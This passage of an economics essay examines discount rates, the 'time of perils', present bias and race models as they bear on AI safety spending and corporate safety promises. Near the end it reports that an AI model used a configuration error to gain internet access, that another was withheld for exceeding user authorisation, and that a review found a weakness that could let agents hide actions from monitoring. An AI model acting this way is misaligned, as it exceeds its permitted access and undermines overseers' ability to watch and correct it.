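His argument counts against assigning astronomical value to cuts in risk, but it leaves the ordinary case for AI safety largely intact. Shulman and Thornley assume their package of safety measures would lower the risk of catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points. If all of that were extinction risk and p were 20 percent, the cut would be worth 0.001/0.2 = 0.005 centuries, or half a year of wellbeing for everyone on Earth. At Jones's value of life, that is about three years of world consumption. Someone who accepts Thorstad's simple model can't use the far future to justify sacrifices of any size for tiny cuts in risk, but she can still support far more spending on safety than governments do now.

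### If the danger passes

The strongest reply is that the risk may be high now and low later. On this view, often traced to the astronomer Carl Sagan, humanity is in a "time of perils" because it has acquired the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. If it gets through this period, it may be safe for a very long time.

Suppose that the dangerous period lasts N centuries with a risk of p in each, and that the risk is much lower in every century after that. Cutting this century's risk by a fraction f still raises the chance of surviving it by fp. Humanity then has to survive the other N − 1 dangerous centuries, which has probability (1 − p)^(N−1), before it reaches the safe future. Leaving out the small gain within the dangerous period itself, the cut is worth

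fp · (1 − p)^(N−1) · V_safe,

where V_safe is the value of the safe future. With p = 20 percent and two dangerous centuries, cutting this century's risk by a tenth raises the chance of reaching safety by 0.02 × 0.8 = 1.6 percentage points. If the risk afterwards is 0.1 percent a century, V_safe is 999 centuries, so the cut is worth 16. The table gives Thorstad's results for other cases, in centuries.

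| Risk per century afterwards | 2 dangerous centuries | 10 dangerous centuries | 50 dangerous centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1 percent | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
| 0.01 percent | 160 | 27 | 0.1 |

The reply works only if the dangerous period is short and the safe period is very safe. Thorstad compares two people who each face a 20 percent chance of dying every day. One faces it for a weekend and can then expect a long life, so she should do nearly everything she can to survive the weekend. The other faces it for a year and will almost certainly die whatever she does, so she would do better to enjoy the days she has.

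He doubts that the danger will pass quickly. People who think the risk is high today usually blame powerful new technology, and future technology will be more powerful still. Sagan and Ord hope that humanity will become wiser, but they don't explain how wisdom would cut the risk by a factor of hundreds or thousands. In his view, greater unity between countries wouldn't be enough. Uniting all countries would increase a government's stake in human survival only 20-fold if it represents 5 percent of the world's population, and less than sevenfold for China and India, which each have more than 15 percent. Safety technology can also create new dangers, because a system that can push an asteroid away from the Earth could also push one towards it.

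These are good reasons not to assume a safe future, but the time-of-perils reply doesn't depend on a safe future being likely, and the discount rate matters again here. Suppose the hazard is 1 percent a year and either stays there forever or falls to 0.001 percent after 50 years. The table shows the value, in years of present wellbeing, of removing a separate one-time risk of one percentage point today.

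| ρ | The danger never passes | The danger passes after 50 years | A 10 percent chance that it passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 607 | 62 |
| 0.1 percent | 0.9 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 1.5 percent | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |

For a planner with ρ = 0, even a 10 percent chance that the danger passes makes today's safety 62 times as valuable as it would be if the danger were permanent. She would need to be extremely confident in Thorstad's doubts to act as if he were right. But a planner with Nordhaus's ρ of 1.5 percent gives so little weight to the centuries in which humanity would be safe that the disagreement about the time of perils hardly matters to her.

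*Extinction risk and longtermism*, a forum reply to Thorstad, makes the related point that when we are uncertain about the extinction hazard, lower estimates count for more, because most of the future's value lies in the worlds where humanity lasts a long time. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng thinks Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent a year is at least ten times too high. If we find 0.1 and 0.01 percent equally plausible and have no other reason to discount, the future is worth either 1,000 or 10,000 years of present wellbeing, or 5,500 on average. Averaging the two hazards first would give only about 1,800.

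The value of preventing an AI disaster depends heavily on whether the danger comes once or keeps recurring. If humanity faces a single dangerous transition to very capable AI and is fairly safe afterwards, preventing a disaster during that transition is worth nearly the whole future. A well-behaved AI might also end the time of perils by managing the other dangers, a possibility Thorstad mentions but doesn't assess. But if every new generation of AI brings a similar risk for thousands of years, making the next one safer secures little more than the time until the following one arrives. In that case, a patient planner would put more of her safety budget into knowledge and institutions that also protect people from later systems.

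## Where the model stops counting

For a patient planner, most of the value of survival lies centuries away, further ahead than anyone can forecast. One response is to add up wellbeing only as far as a chosen year, called the horizon. This has much the same effect as discounting, though it may look more modest.

If yearly wellbeing is constant, a planner who doesn't discount and stops after 100 years values the future at 100 years of present wellbeing, as does a planner who counts every year and discounts at 1 percent. If the first planner also discounts, the horizon reduces the future's value further. Let R be her combined rate, ρ plus the hazard. The years up to her horizon T are worth (1 − e^(-RT))/R, the same as an endless future discounted at R/(1 − e^(-RT)). The table shows this for a 100-year horizon.

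| Combined rate (R) | Whole future, in years of present wellbeing | First 100 years only | Share of value beyond year 100 | Rate that has the same effect as R plus the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 percent | 1,000 | 95 | 90 percent | 1.05 percent |
| 1 percent | 100 | 63 | 37 percent | 1.6 percent |
| 3 percent | 33 | 32 | 5 percent | 3.2 percent |

The horizon barely affects the planner at 3 percent, but it multiplies the most patient planner's rate by ten.

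It can also reverse her decisions. The next table shows the highest one-time extinction risk she would accept for AI, assuming Jones's value of life and a constant population.

| R | Singularity, η = 2, all years | Singularity, η = 2, 100 years | 10 percent growth, η = 1, all years | 10 percent growth, η = 1, 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 percent | 10 percent | 10 percent | 20 percent | 19 percent |
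| 0.1 percent | 0.7 percent | 6.3 percent | 75 percent | 36 percent |

With η = 2, the horizon makes the patient planner accept nine times as much risk, because it removes the later centuries in which people would have become rich without AI. With η = 1, it halves the risk she accepts, because AI's lead over ordinary growth is widest in the years the horizon removes. So a short horizon does not always make the planner more cautious.

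Unlike a discount rate, a 100-year horizon gives full weight to year 100 and none to year 101. In a model with that horizon, an AI certain to kill everyone in year 101 would look harmless.

### Terminal values

A modeller can avoid this cutoff by adding a terminal value, a single number for the value of everything after the last modelled year. The usual formula divides the yearly wellbeing at that point by ρ + h. Jones's simpler model in effect does this from the first day by dividing by ρ.

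Dividing by ρ + h assumes that population, living standards and the hazard all stay constant forever. It also assumes that births fall enough to keep longer lives from enlarging the population. If total wellbeing grows at a yearly rate k, the divisor is ρ + h − k, and small changes in k can change the result a lot when ρ + h is small.

Suppose that a safety programme lowers everyone's wellbeing by 1 percent for 50 years and then removes a one-time extinction risk of 0.1 percentage points. With a combined rate of 0.1 percent, the loss equals 0.49 years of present wellbeing. The programme's benefit depends on the terminal value.

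| What happens after year 50 | Divisor | Terminal value today, in years of present wellbeing | Benefit of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.1 percent | 951 | 0.95 years |
| Population grows by 0.05 percent a year | 0.05 percent | 1,902 | 1.9 years |
| Population shrinks by 0.1 percent a year | 0.2 percent | 476 | 0.48 years |
| A new danger adds 0.2 percent a year to the hazard | 0.3 percent | 317 | 0.32 years |

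The programme passes in the first two rows and fails in the last two, although the modelled 50 years are the same in every row. At a combined rate of 3 percent it fails in every row by a wide margin, so a planner who uses that rate doesn't need a careful estimate of the terminal value.

An error does less damage when the planner is choosing a budget than when the planner is making a yes-or-no decision, which an error can reverse. In Jones's spending model, doubling the value of the future adds at most 10 percent of GDP to the safety budget.

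Using the same terminal value for every policy also means assuming that they all leave the world in the same state. A safety programme that builds lasting knowledge should get a higher terminal value than one that only delays a dangerous system.

### Reporting risk and services separately

Gan avoids using a terminal value by keeping risk separate from services and counting services only over a fixed period. The safety-first plan with the 8 percent risk loses 13 percent of service value if that period is five years, but all of it if the period is two years, because customers get no services until month 30.

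The two percentages are so far apart because services grow quickly. In Gan's scenario, computing power doubles every six months and the value of services eventually doubles every year. At full speed, five years of services are worth 13.65 times as much as two years. If the same growth continued for ten years, the plan would reduce the ten-year total by only about 0.4 percent. A longer window therefore makes the loss from safety look smaller here, even though customers lose the same services. The result also depends on how long AI development takes. If the full-speed path takes 36 months instead of 18, the same kind of plan reduces five-year services by 43 percent, because customers then wait until month 48.

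Reporting the results this way lets Gan avoid putting a value on humanity's future or choosing a ρ for distant centuries. But someone choosing between plans still has to compare risk with services. If safety research is as productive as Gan's central estimate, the safety-first plan leaves a 2 percent risk, while a less cautious plan gives up 4.1 percent of five years' AI services and leaves an 8 percent risk. The safety-first plan gives up another 9 percent of services to remove six percentage points of risk. That is worthwhile if a catastrophe would be more than about 1.5 times as bad as losing all five years of services. A catastrophe that kills most people would easily be that bad, but this isn't obvious from the percentages.

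Gan also doesn't weight services by the chance that anyone survives to use them. If a catastrophe ended all services, the full-speed path, with its 75 percent risk, would deliver at most 27 percent of its five-year value on average, and the safety-first plan would deliver about 80 percent. On that measure, customers gain from the slower plan even if they care only about the next five years.

Gan's main scenario sets the risk from AI to zero once AI can outperform top human experts at nearly every mental task.

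### Sums that never settle

Gan needs a fixed window because the total over all future years would be infinite when the value of services doubles every year and the discount rate is only 3 percent. The welfare sum W is also infinite if population grows at least as fast as ρ + h and each person's wellbeing stays constant or rises. Every policy that leaves some chance of survival then has infinite value, so the planner can't rank a 1 percent risk of extinction above a 90 percent risk.

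She could compare running totals instead. Under an overtaking rule, one policy beats another if its running total eventually becomes larger and stays larger. This can rank two policies whose totals are both infinite, but not if they keep switching which is larger.

It also doesn't make the answers any more reasonable. Suppose a planner doesn't discount the future and faces no background hazard, and an AI would raise population growth from 0.5 to 0.6 percent a year but has a 90 percent chance of killing everyone on the first day. The expected total with AI pulls ahead after about 2,500 years, so under this rule the planner adopts the AI. By then, the population without AI would have grown about 250,000-fold, to two thousand trillion people.

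No planet could support that many people, which suggests a better remedy. If population eventually levels off, any positive ρ or lasting hazard makes the sum finite. Settling space relaxes the limit but doesn't remove it. People spreading outwards at a constant speed occupy a sphere whose volume grows with the cube of time, and a cube eventually loses to any exponential decline:

∫₀^∞ t³ · e^(-ht) dt = 6/h⁴.

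The total is finite for any constant hazard above zero, but its size depends almost entirely on that hazard, which nobody can measure. Halving the hazard makes the total 16 times as large, and cutting the hazard to a tenth makes the total 10,000 times as large.

### Why uncertainty lowers the rate over time

Nobody knows the right discount rate. *Why the Far-Distant Future Should Be Discounted at Its Lowest Possible Rate* (Weitzman, 1998) showed that a planner facing this uncertainty should average the discount *factors* rather than the rates.

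Suppose that the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent forever. A dollar in year t is then worth, on average,

A(t) = ½e^(-0.01t) + ½e^(-0.05t).

After 200 years the first factor is 13.5 percent and the second is 0.005 percent, so A is 6.8 percent. A constant rate of 1.35 percent gives the same weight. Discounting at the average rate of 3 percent gives 0.25 percent, which is too low by a factor of 27.

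| Years from now | Average discount factor | Constant rate with the same effect | Rate from that year to the next |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 76 percent | 2.8 percent | 2.6 percent |
| 50 | 34 percent | 2.1 percent | 1.5 percent |
| 100 | 19 percent | 1.7 percent | 1.1 percent |
| 200 | 6.8 percent | 1.35 percent | 1.0 percent |

The last column is the speed at which A is falling. In general, if rate rⱼ has probability pⱼ, it is

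−A'(t)/A(t) = Σ pⱼrⱼe^(-rⱼt) / Σ pⱼe^(-rⱼt).

This is an average of the possible rates, each weighted by its probability times its discount factor. At first the weights equal the probabilities, so the average is 3 percent. As time passes, the discount factors for higher rates shrink faster, so those rates lose weight and the average falls towards the lowest possible rate.

The discount rate falls with distance only if differences between the possible rates persist for a long time. If the rate jumped at random between 1 and 5 percent every year, high and low years would mostly cancel out, and the planner should use 2.98 percent at every distance. Newell and Pizer (2003), in *Discounting the distant future*, stated this condition explicitly and used two centuries of American interest rates to measure how much uncertainty lowers the long-run rate.

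In *Should we Discount the Far-Distant Future at its Lowest Possible Rate?*, Gollier (2009) objected that Weitzman had arbitrarily assumed that society should accept any investment with a positive expected *present* value. A planner who instead compares values in year 200 would average how much a dollar invested today would grow, which is 7.4-fold at 1 percent and 22,000-fold at 5 percent. That average corresponds to a constant rate of 4.65 percent. Over longer periods the corresponding rate approaches the highest possible one, so the same beliefs about interest rates lead to the opposite advice.

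*How should the distant future be discounted when discount rates are uncertain?* (Gollier and Weitzman, 2010) settled the disagreement by assuming that people adjust their consumption to the rate they face. The long-run rate then falls to its lowest possible value, as Weitzman had said. Part of the intuition is that a future in which investments return 5 percent for 200 years is likely to be very rich, so an extra dollar would do little good there. A simple average of dollars in year 200 doesn't account for this.

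The argument is simpler for an uncertain extinction hazard, because the average of e^(-ht) is the chance of surviving to time t. The discount rate falls over time because longer survival is evidence of a lower hazard. If the hazard is equally likely to be 1 or 5 percent a year, people still alive after 200 years would have strong evidence that it was 1 percent, with odds of about 3,000 to 1 against 5 percent. A planner who expects to learn this has no reason to abandon her plans later, unlike someone who gives the present special weight.

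Doubt about ρ is harder to treat this way, because no future discovery would reveal its true value. If a planner averages discount factors across moral views, the most patient view almost entirely determines how much weight the distant future gets, and people who hold the other views have no obvious reason to accept that.

### How long our influence lasts

Even if humanity has a long future, what we do today may make little difference to it. Tarsney's *The Epistemic Challenge to Longtermism* examines how quickly the effects of our actions would have to fade for the near future to be the better focus for a donor.

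Tarsney compares two ways to spend $1 million. Public health programmes in poor countries would provide about 10,000 years of healthy life. Work against existential risks would raise humanity's chance of surviving the next thousand years by two in a hundred trillion. This figure is deliberately low. He assumes that all human labour over those thousand years could raise the chance by one percentage point, and credits the donor with the share of that increase that $1 million buys.

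The benefit of averting a catastrophe lasts until some later event makes it irrelevant. A second catastrophe might destroy the civilisation that was saved from the first. Or another intelligent species might have replaced humanity if it had died out, so saving humanity would matter less from the time that species would have appeared. If the chance of such an event is the same every year, the expected benefit falls exponentially, as it would under a constant discount rate.

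If people stay on Earth, where six billion years of healthy life are at stake each year, the donation produces 0.00012 expected years of healthy life annually for as long as the benefit lasts. It beats the health programmes only if the fading rate is below about 0.0000012 percent a year, or one in 83 million. If people spread to other stars at a tenth of the speed of light, the threshold rises to 0.0135 percent, about one in 7,400. Stern's hazard of 0.1 percent exceeds both thresholds. Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall's upper limit on natural extinction risk, 0.0012 percent, is below the threshold for settling space but still above the one for staying on Earth.

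These thresholds depend heavily on Tarsney's pessimism about how much money can lower the risk. If $1 million lowered it by one in ten billion and the solar system supported a hundred times as much wellbeing as today, the Earthbound threshold would be 0.6 percent a year. He also counts no benefit from safety work in the first thousand years. Shulman and Thornley, however, found that saving people alive today could justify a large safety package on its own.

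The longer a difference lasts, the more a long future adds to its value. Tarsney suggests that preventing extinction may therefore be worth more than reforming institutions, since later generations can undo a reform or adopt it anyway. The same is true of AI laws. If there is a 5 percent chance each year that a safety law is repealed, or that a later government would have passed it anyway, the difference it makes lasts 20 years on average. The law could still matter for much longer if it prevents an extinction during that time.

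When Tarsney allows for uncertainty, the unlikely but very stable futures dominate the expected value, much as the lowest rate does in Weitzman's result. He gives space settlement a one-in-a-thousand chance and, if it happens, a one-in-a-thousand chance that the fading rate is one in a million or lower. That scenario alone makes the donation to reduce existential risk worth about 47 times the health programmes. Tarsney accepts this as the result of maximising expected value, but worries about letting such small probabilities decide the matter. Adding a pure time preference, ρ, of just 0.1 percent a year would wipe out the advantage, because the planner would discount even a very stable future at that rate.

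## Why governments and firms act less patiently than they promise

The planners discussed so far choose a policy once and stick to it. Governments and companies can choose again every year, and often they no longer want to do what they planned. Economists call this time inconsistency, and the simplest model of it is present bias.

Suppose a safety measure costs 10 now and returns 12 a year later. Ordinary discounting aside, a government with present bias gives today full weight and everything after today a weight of 0.7. It refuses to act now because the return is worth only 0.7 × 12 = 8.4 to it, less than the cost of 10. If it plans to act next year, both the cost and the return lie in the future, so the plan is worth 0.7 × (12 − 10) = 1.4 and the government promises to carry it out. When next year comes, the cost is 10 and the return is worth 8.4 again, so the government refuses again.

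Ordinary impatience doesn't produce this pattern. A government that gives each year 0.7 times the weight of the year before would also refuse to act today, but it wouldn't promise to act next year, because it would value next year's cost at 7 and the return a year later at only 5.9.

The usual formula gives wellbeing t years from now a weight of β · e^(-ρt) and wellbeing today a weight of 1. In *Investment Policy for Time-Inconsistent Discounters*, Harstad (2015) traces this formula to a 1968 paper by Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak, who used it to model a generation that cares less about its descendants than about itself. He also cites two sets of estimates of how individuals discount. In one, the short-run rate is 15 percent a year and the long-run rate is 3.8 percent. In the other, the short-run rate is between 11 and 91 percent and the long-run rate is 0.1 percent. If the short-run rate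 applies to the first year, β is between about 0.5 and 0.9. These estimates come from private decisions about work and saving, so they are only a rough guide to how people vote or govern.

A government that gives future costs and benefits a weight of 0.7 relative to present ones can keep postponing safety spending that it considers worthwhile. On Shulman and Thornley's harshest assumptions, their $400 billion package against catastrophes brings benefits of $646 billion, which the government counts as $452 billion, still more than the cost. But if it starts next year instead, the cost counts as $280 billion, a saving of $120 billion, while the benefit lost by waiting, about a tenth of the total, counts as $45 billion. The government therefore waits, and next year it has the same reason to wait again.

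A government with this bias starts a package immediately only if the package is worth more than about 4.3 times its cost. Shulman and Thornley's package is worth over 20 times its cost on the assumptions they find more reasonable, so such a government would start it immediately. A government that foresees its own delays may also start sooner, because it knows that if it doesn't act now, it may never act.

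### Elections and disagreement

Elections can create present bias in politicians who have none of their own. Suppose the party in power has an even chance of governing in any later year, and cares 40 percent as much about results in years when its opponents govern. Every later year then gets a weight of 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.7, compared with 1 for the current year.

Voters may add to the problem. In *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (2009), Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra compared American election results with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, even though a dollar of preparation prevented about $15 of later damage. Impatience may not be the only reason, since a voter notices a relief cheque but may never hear about a flood that a levee prevented. Politicians respond to what they think voters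 want. When more than 1,500 elected politicians chose between short-term and long-term solutions to a local problem, their beliefs about how far ahead voters look strongly predicted their choices.

A group can be present-biased even if none of its members is. Jackson and Yariv (2011), in *Collective Dynamic Choice*, give the example of two people who share everything and add up their utilities. One multiplies utility by 0.5 for each day of delay and the other by 0.8. Given a choice between 10 units of utility each today and 15 each tomorrow, they compare 20 with 15 × (0.5 + 0.8) = 19.5 and take the 10. If both options are delayed by a day, they compare 13 with 13.35 and plan to wait for the 15, but when the next day arrives, they take the 10 instead.

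Jackson and Yariv prove that this problem extends well beyond adding up utilities. If people discount at different constant rates, any collective measure of utility that respects unanimous preferences either follows one person's preferences alone or is time-inconsistent. Majority voting doesn't solve the problem, because it can produce cycles in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. In their laboratory experiments, people chose on behalf of others who had different discount factors. Three-quarters of the choosers showed present bias, and fewer than 2 percent were time-consistent.

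For decisions about AI, the relevant disagreement is over ρ. If half of a society uses a ρ of 0.1 percent and the other half uses 5 percent, their combined rate is about 2.5 percent between this year and next, but only 0.14 percent between years 100 and 101. People today would like their successors to be very patient, but successors with the same mix of views will start again at 2.5 percent. This helps explain why long-range plans don't last, but it can't explain why governments break promises within a year or two, because the combined rate falls by less than a tenth of a percentage point over the first year.

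In *Collective Intertemporal Choice*, Millner and Heal (2016) reply that the theorem also assumes that society weighs its members the same way at every date. Collective choices can be consistent if each person's weight shrinks over time at her own discount rate. In Jackson and Yariv's example, the impatient person's share of the weight would fall from 50 to 38 percent after one day, and to less than 1 percent after ten. The two would then stick to their plan, and the patient person would have a growing influence on their choices.

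Millner and Heal argue that this can be fair. In their example, twin sisters inherit equal shares of a fortune at 60, and the impatient one spends hers much faster. A planner who gave the sisters equal weight ten years later would take money from the patient one to support the other. But they accept that using the same weights at every date may be more realistic when different generations make the decisions. That seems right for democracies, since each new electorate counts its own members equally and has little reason to adopt the weights its grandparents would have preferred.

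### Investing to change what successors will choose

A government that expects its successors to break its promises can try to lower the cost of keeping them. Suppose research today would cut the cost of next year's safety measure from 10 to 8. Next year's government would then act, because the discounted benefit of 8.4 would exceed the cost. Valued from today, the research is worth 0.7 × (12 − 8) = 2.8. A government that naively expected its successor to act anyway would count only the cost saving, 0.7 × 2 = 1.4, and would spend too little on the research.

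Harstad works out how large this extra motive is. Let c be the cost of taking a later action, a, such as cutting pollution. This cost depends on how much equipment or knowledge, k, people have built beforehand. If k affects only the cost of the action, the right subsidy for k is

s = (1/β − 1) × (∂c/∂a) / (−∂c/∂k) × da/dk.

The first factor is 0.43 when β is 0.7, and zero without present bias. The last factor is the amount by which an extra unit of k increases the later action. Clean energy makes later governments cut pollution more, so today's government should subsidise it. Drilling equipment makes them cut less, so today's government should tax it, even if markets otherwise work perfectly. Harstad also favours taxing sea walls and other ways of adapting to climate change, because people who are well protected have less reason to cut emissions.

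The same reasoning supports public funding for AI safety tests that make later rules cheap to follow. It counts against building data centres that recover their costs only if AI development never slows, because their owners will lobby against a pause. Some safety research can both help and hinder later restraint, because a method that makes a model easier to control can also make it more profitable to release.

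### Two firms and a moving safety threshold

Companies can fall short of their safety promises even without present bias. *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that discount their profits at a constant rate, r.

At every moment, each firm chooses how fast to develop its technology, from zero (a pause) to one (racing). A safety threshold, the highest level of capability the world can handle safely, rises at a fixed speed z between zero and one. Only while the leading firm is above the threshold is there a yearly hazard h of a disaster that permanently ends both firms' profits. A firm's profit grows at rate a when it races and shrinks at rate b when its rival races, where a is larger than b.

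Start with both firms at the threshold, and let the hazard above it be constant. If both race forever, each firm is worth 1/(r − (a − b) + h) years of its current profit. If both keep pace with the threshold, profits grow more slowly but no disaster happens, and each firm is worth 1/(r − z(a − b)). Both are better off pacing if

h > (1 − z)(a − b).

That isn't always enough to prevent a race. A leading firm whose rival will race no matter what gives up (1 − z)a in profit growth by slowing to the speed of the threshold, because its rival doesn't slow down in return. It gains by slowing only if

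h > (1 − z)a.

With made-up values of a = 40 percent, b = 30 percent and z = 0.5, the two cutoffs are 5 and 20 percent a year. The firms can't sustain pacing below 5 percent, and always racing is no longer an equilibrium above 20 percent. In between, they may pace or race, depending on what each expects the other to do. At a hazard of 10 percent and r = 15 percent, each firm is worth 10 years of profit if both pace and 6.7 if both race, but they can still get stuck racing.

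Jones's planner would refuse to run an AI with a hazard above 1.7 percent a year, even for 10 percent growth. Firms tolerate a higher hazard because a disaster costs them only their profits, while the planner also counts everyone's lives.

The discount rate doesn't appear in either cutoff. The rate does matter when the hazard rises as the leader moves further above the threshold, because racing is then fairly safe at first and becomes dangerous later. A patient firm gives those dangerous years more weight than an impatient one does. The next table uses the same values of a, b and z, with a hazard that starts at zero and rises by one percentage point for each year of racing. The last column gives the constant hazard that would make racing equally valuable.

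| Firms' discount rate (r) | Value if both pace, in years of profit | Value if both race, in years of profit | Equivalent constant hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 percent | 4.0 | 4.2 | 3.7 percent |
| 15 percent | 10.0 | 8.8 | 6.4 percent |
| 12 percent | 14.3 | 10.8 | 7.3 percent |

Lowering r from 30 to 15 percent moves the firms past the 5 percent cutoff, so pacing becomes possible. But even at r = 10 percent, the lowest value the model allows here, the equivalent hazard is only 8 percent, so more patience cannot raise it to the 20 percent at which racing would stop being an equilibrium.

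Secrecy makes pacing harder. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that see a rival's progress only when it deploys a new model, so a firm can build a lead before anyone reacts. With a constant hazard of 10 percent and r = 15 percent, firms can sustain pacing with a delay of up to 3.3 years between developing a model and deploying it. At a hazard of 6 percent, the longest delay is only about 8 months. They suggest placing outside evaluators inside the companies to report on progress before deployment.

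The firms in this model know where the safety threshold is, and the threshold rises at the same speed whatever they do. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) instead lets firms divide their resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, a larger share goes to speed, and a disaster becomes more likely once artificial general intelligence arrives. If the market is large enough, firms race to build it even though they expect to be worse off if they succeed.

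### What AI companies have done with their promises

A company may break a safety promise because it is present-biased, in which case it would do so even without rivals. If competitive pressure is the cause, the company would keep the promise under a rule that also bound its rivals. The company may also have learned something new, and then changing the plan may be right.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy used to include a pledge to pause development if the company's safeguards were inadequate. The version that took effect in February 2026 dropped that pledge, and Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. That condition suggests that competition drove the change, because a company with only present bias wouldn't care how close its rivals were. But the pledge also required little sacrifice while dangerous models seemed far away, and more as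 they got closer. A company that no longer wanted to make that sacrifice could also give its rivals as the reason.

OpenAI did accept delays in 2026. It paused training of its most capable models in September, after one of them used a configuration error to get limited internet access. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), training restarted on October 1, with stronger security and no internet access. OpenAI also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it wasn't good enough at staying within what users had authorised. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that the company released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, nearly two months later. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes both decisions as part of pacing the company's work. OpenAI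 has also introduced safety cases (structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use) and accepts that its new requirements slow releases.

New information is the best explanation for the September pause, since it followed an incident. OpenAI may still have been too impatient beforehand, because a present-biased company would also tend to put off security work until something went wrong. Neither delay is much evidence of how the company values later generations. A model that exceeds its instructions could drive away customers within months, so even a fairly impatient company has reason to hold it back.

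It's also hard for outsiders to judge whether the pause was long enough. The evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported in October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found several weaknesses in OpenAI's internal systems. One could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told the evaluators it had fixed every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the fixes.

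The White House Accord on Super Intelligence looks more like the promise in the opening example. Six companies signed it on September 29, 2026. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) reports that they agreed to monitor their models, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire outside auditors and make a board committee responsible for acting on the audits. The law firm notes that the accord has no formal enforcement mechanism, although President Trump called it "morally binding". Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page. Signing required very little of the companies and most of the work came later, so their signatures are weak evidence of patience.

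The deadlines that followed are a better test. On December 3, the White House announced that the companies would set up the internal teams and hire the auditors by the end of the month, and have minimum standards for their controls by January 31, 2027. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) quotes a softer commitment on the board committees, which is that the companies "will aim" for them to meet by the January date. Deadlines this close leave little room for postponement. But none of these steps requires a company to slow down, so a company could meet every deadline and still race.

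### Rules that hold when the bill arrives

In the opening example, the government would be willing to pass a law today that requires the safety measure next year. Next year it would gain 10 − 8.4 = 1.6 by repealing the law, so the law works if the time, lost votes or embarrassment involved in repeal would outweigh that gain. When the problem is competition, laws also have an advantage over company policies because they can bind every firm in a country.

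Treaties can make a promise harder to drop. In Harstad and Kessler's *Present Bias in Politics and Self-Committing Treaties*, governments join environmental agreements partly to bind their successors. Time inconsistency leads more countries to sign, especially when their politics are unstable and polarised. If the same is true of AI, the governments that are worst at keeping promises at home may have the most to gain from a treaty, but only if leaving it carries a substantial penalty.

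Some countries have instead created offices to speak for future people. If a third person who doesn't discount at all joins the group in Jackson and Yariv's example, the group's total value today is 30 for taking the 10 units now and 34.5 for waiting for the 15, so it waits. But if the later reward is 12.5, the group again takes the 10 today while planning to wait tomorrow. A representative for the future therefore makes the group more patient, but its choices can still be inconsistent over time. Such an office is also easy to get rid of. Israel's parliament appointed a commissioner for future generations in 2001 and didn't replace him when his term ended five years later.

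Binding rules can do harm when there is still a lot to learn. Suppose a safety measure will return either 20 or 4, with equal probability, and the government finds out which just before it has to pay the 10. A law that requires the measure in both cases gains 2 on average. A present-biased government free to decide pays when the return is 20, because 0.7 × 20 = 14 is more than 10, and refuses when it is 4. It gains 5 on average, so discretion is better despite the bias. If the possible returns are 13 and 11, the same government refuses in both cases and gains nothing, while the law still gains 2.

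People know so little about AI risk that the first case may often be more realistic. Laws can also benefit the companies they are meant to restrain. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, has warned that companies may use safety concerns to lobby for rules that keep competitors out. But discretion is harder to defend for decisions that could cause extinction, because a government can't undo a mistaken release the way it can end a mistaken pause.

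A rule can also depend on the evidence. A law that requires the measure whenever its return is above 10 gains 5 in the first case and 2 in the second, as much as a perfectly patient government would gain. Rules that require stronger safeguards or a pause once a model passes a certain capability test work the same way.

A company that writes and runs its own test for danger can reinterpret the result when a pause becomes expensive. Outside assessors help only if they can see models before release and a bad result has consequences. The accord's auditors will work for the companies they audit, and its only provision for acting on their findings is a committee of each company's own board. A test that applies to just one company also leaves the competitive problem in place, because the first company to reach the limit would have to stop while its rivals caught up.

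## Rules that weigh generations without a constant discount rate

Economists and philosophers who object to discounted utilitarianism have proposed other rules, mostly with saving and natural resources in mind. The same problem arises for all of them when the number of generations is infinite.

### Equal treatment over an infinite future

A planner can treat N generations equally by giving each a weight of 1/N. But Chichilnisky (2009) points out in *Avoiding Extinction* that this weight shrinks to zero as N grows, so the planner would ignore a gain to any single generation. Giving every generation the same fixed weight above zero leads back to infinite totals.

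The formal results concern two conditions, anonymity and strong Pareto. Under anonymity, swapping the wellbeing of any two generations makes a future neither better nor worse. Under strong Pareto, a future is better if at least one generation gains and none loses.

- Koopmans's result, that a continuous ranking that responds to every gain has to favour earlier generations, dates from 1960. (Continuity means that futures that differ very little for every generation are close together in the ranking.) His full set of conditions leaves only discounted utilitarianism. One of them is that two futures with the same first generation keep their order when the planner leaves that generation out.
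- Peter Diamond (1965) showed that no complete, continuous ranking satisfies both anonymity and strong Pareto.
- Kaushik Basu and Tapan Mitra (2003) dropped continuity and showed that no numerical score can satisfy both conditions. According to *On the Representation and Construction of Equitable Social Welfare Orders* (2020), this holds even if wellbeing can take only two values.

Basu and Mitra's proof shows that the scores would need more non-overlapping gaps between them than the number line can hold. Suppose that each generation lives either well or badly, and label each one with a different fraction between 0 and 1. For any point p between 0 and 1, let A(p) be the future in which the generations with labels below p live well and the rest live badly. Let B(p) be the same future with one more generation living well. Strong Pareto requires B(p) to score higher than A(p), so there is a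 gap between their scores.

Let q be a higher point than p. Infinitely many generations live well in A(q) but badly in A(p), so A(q) ranks above B(p), after swapping two generations in B(p) if necessary. The gap for q therefore lies entirely above the gap for p. This means that each point between 0 and 1 must have a gap containing a fraction that no other gap contains. But there are more points than fractions, so no such score exists.

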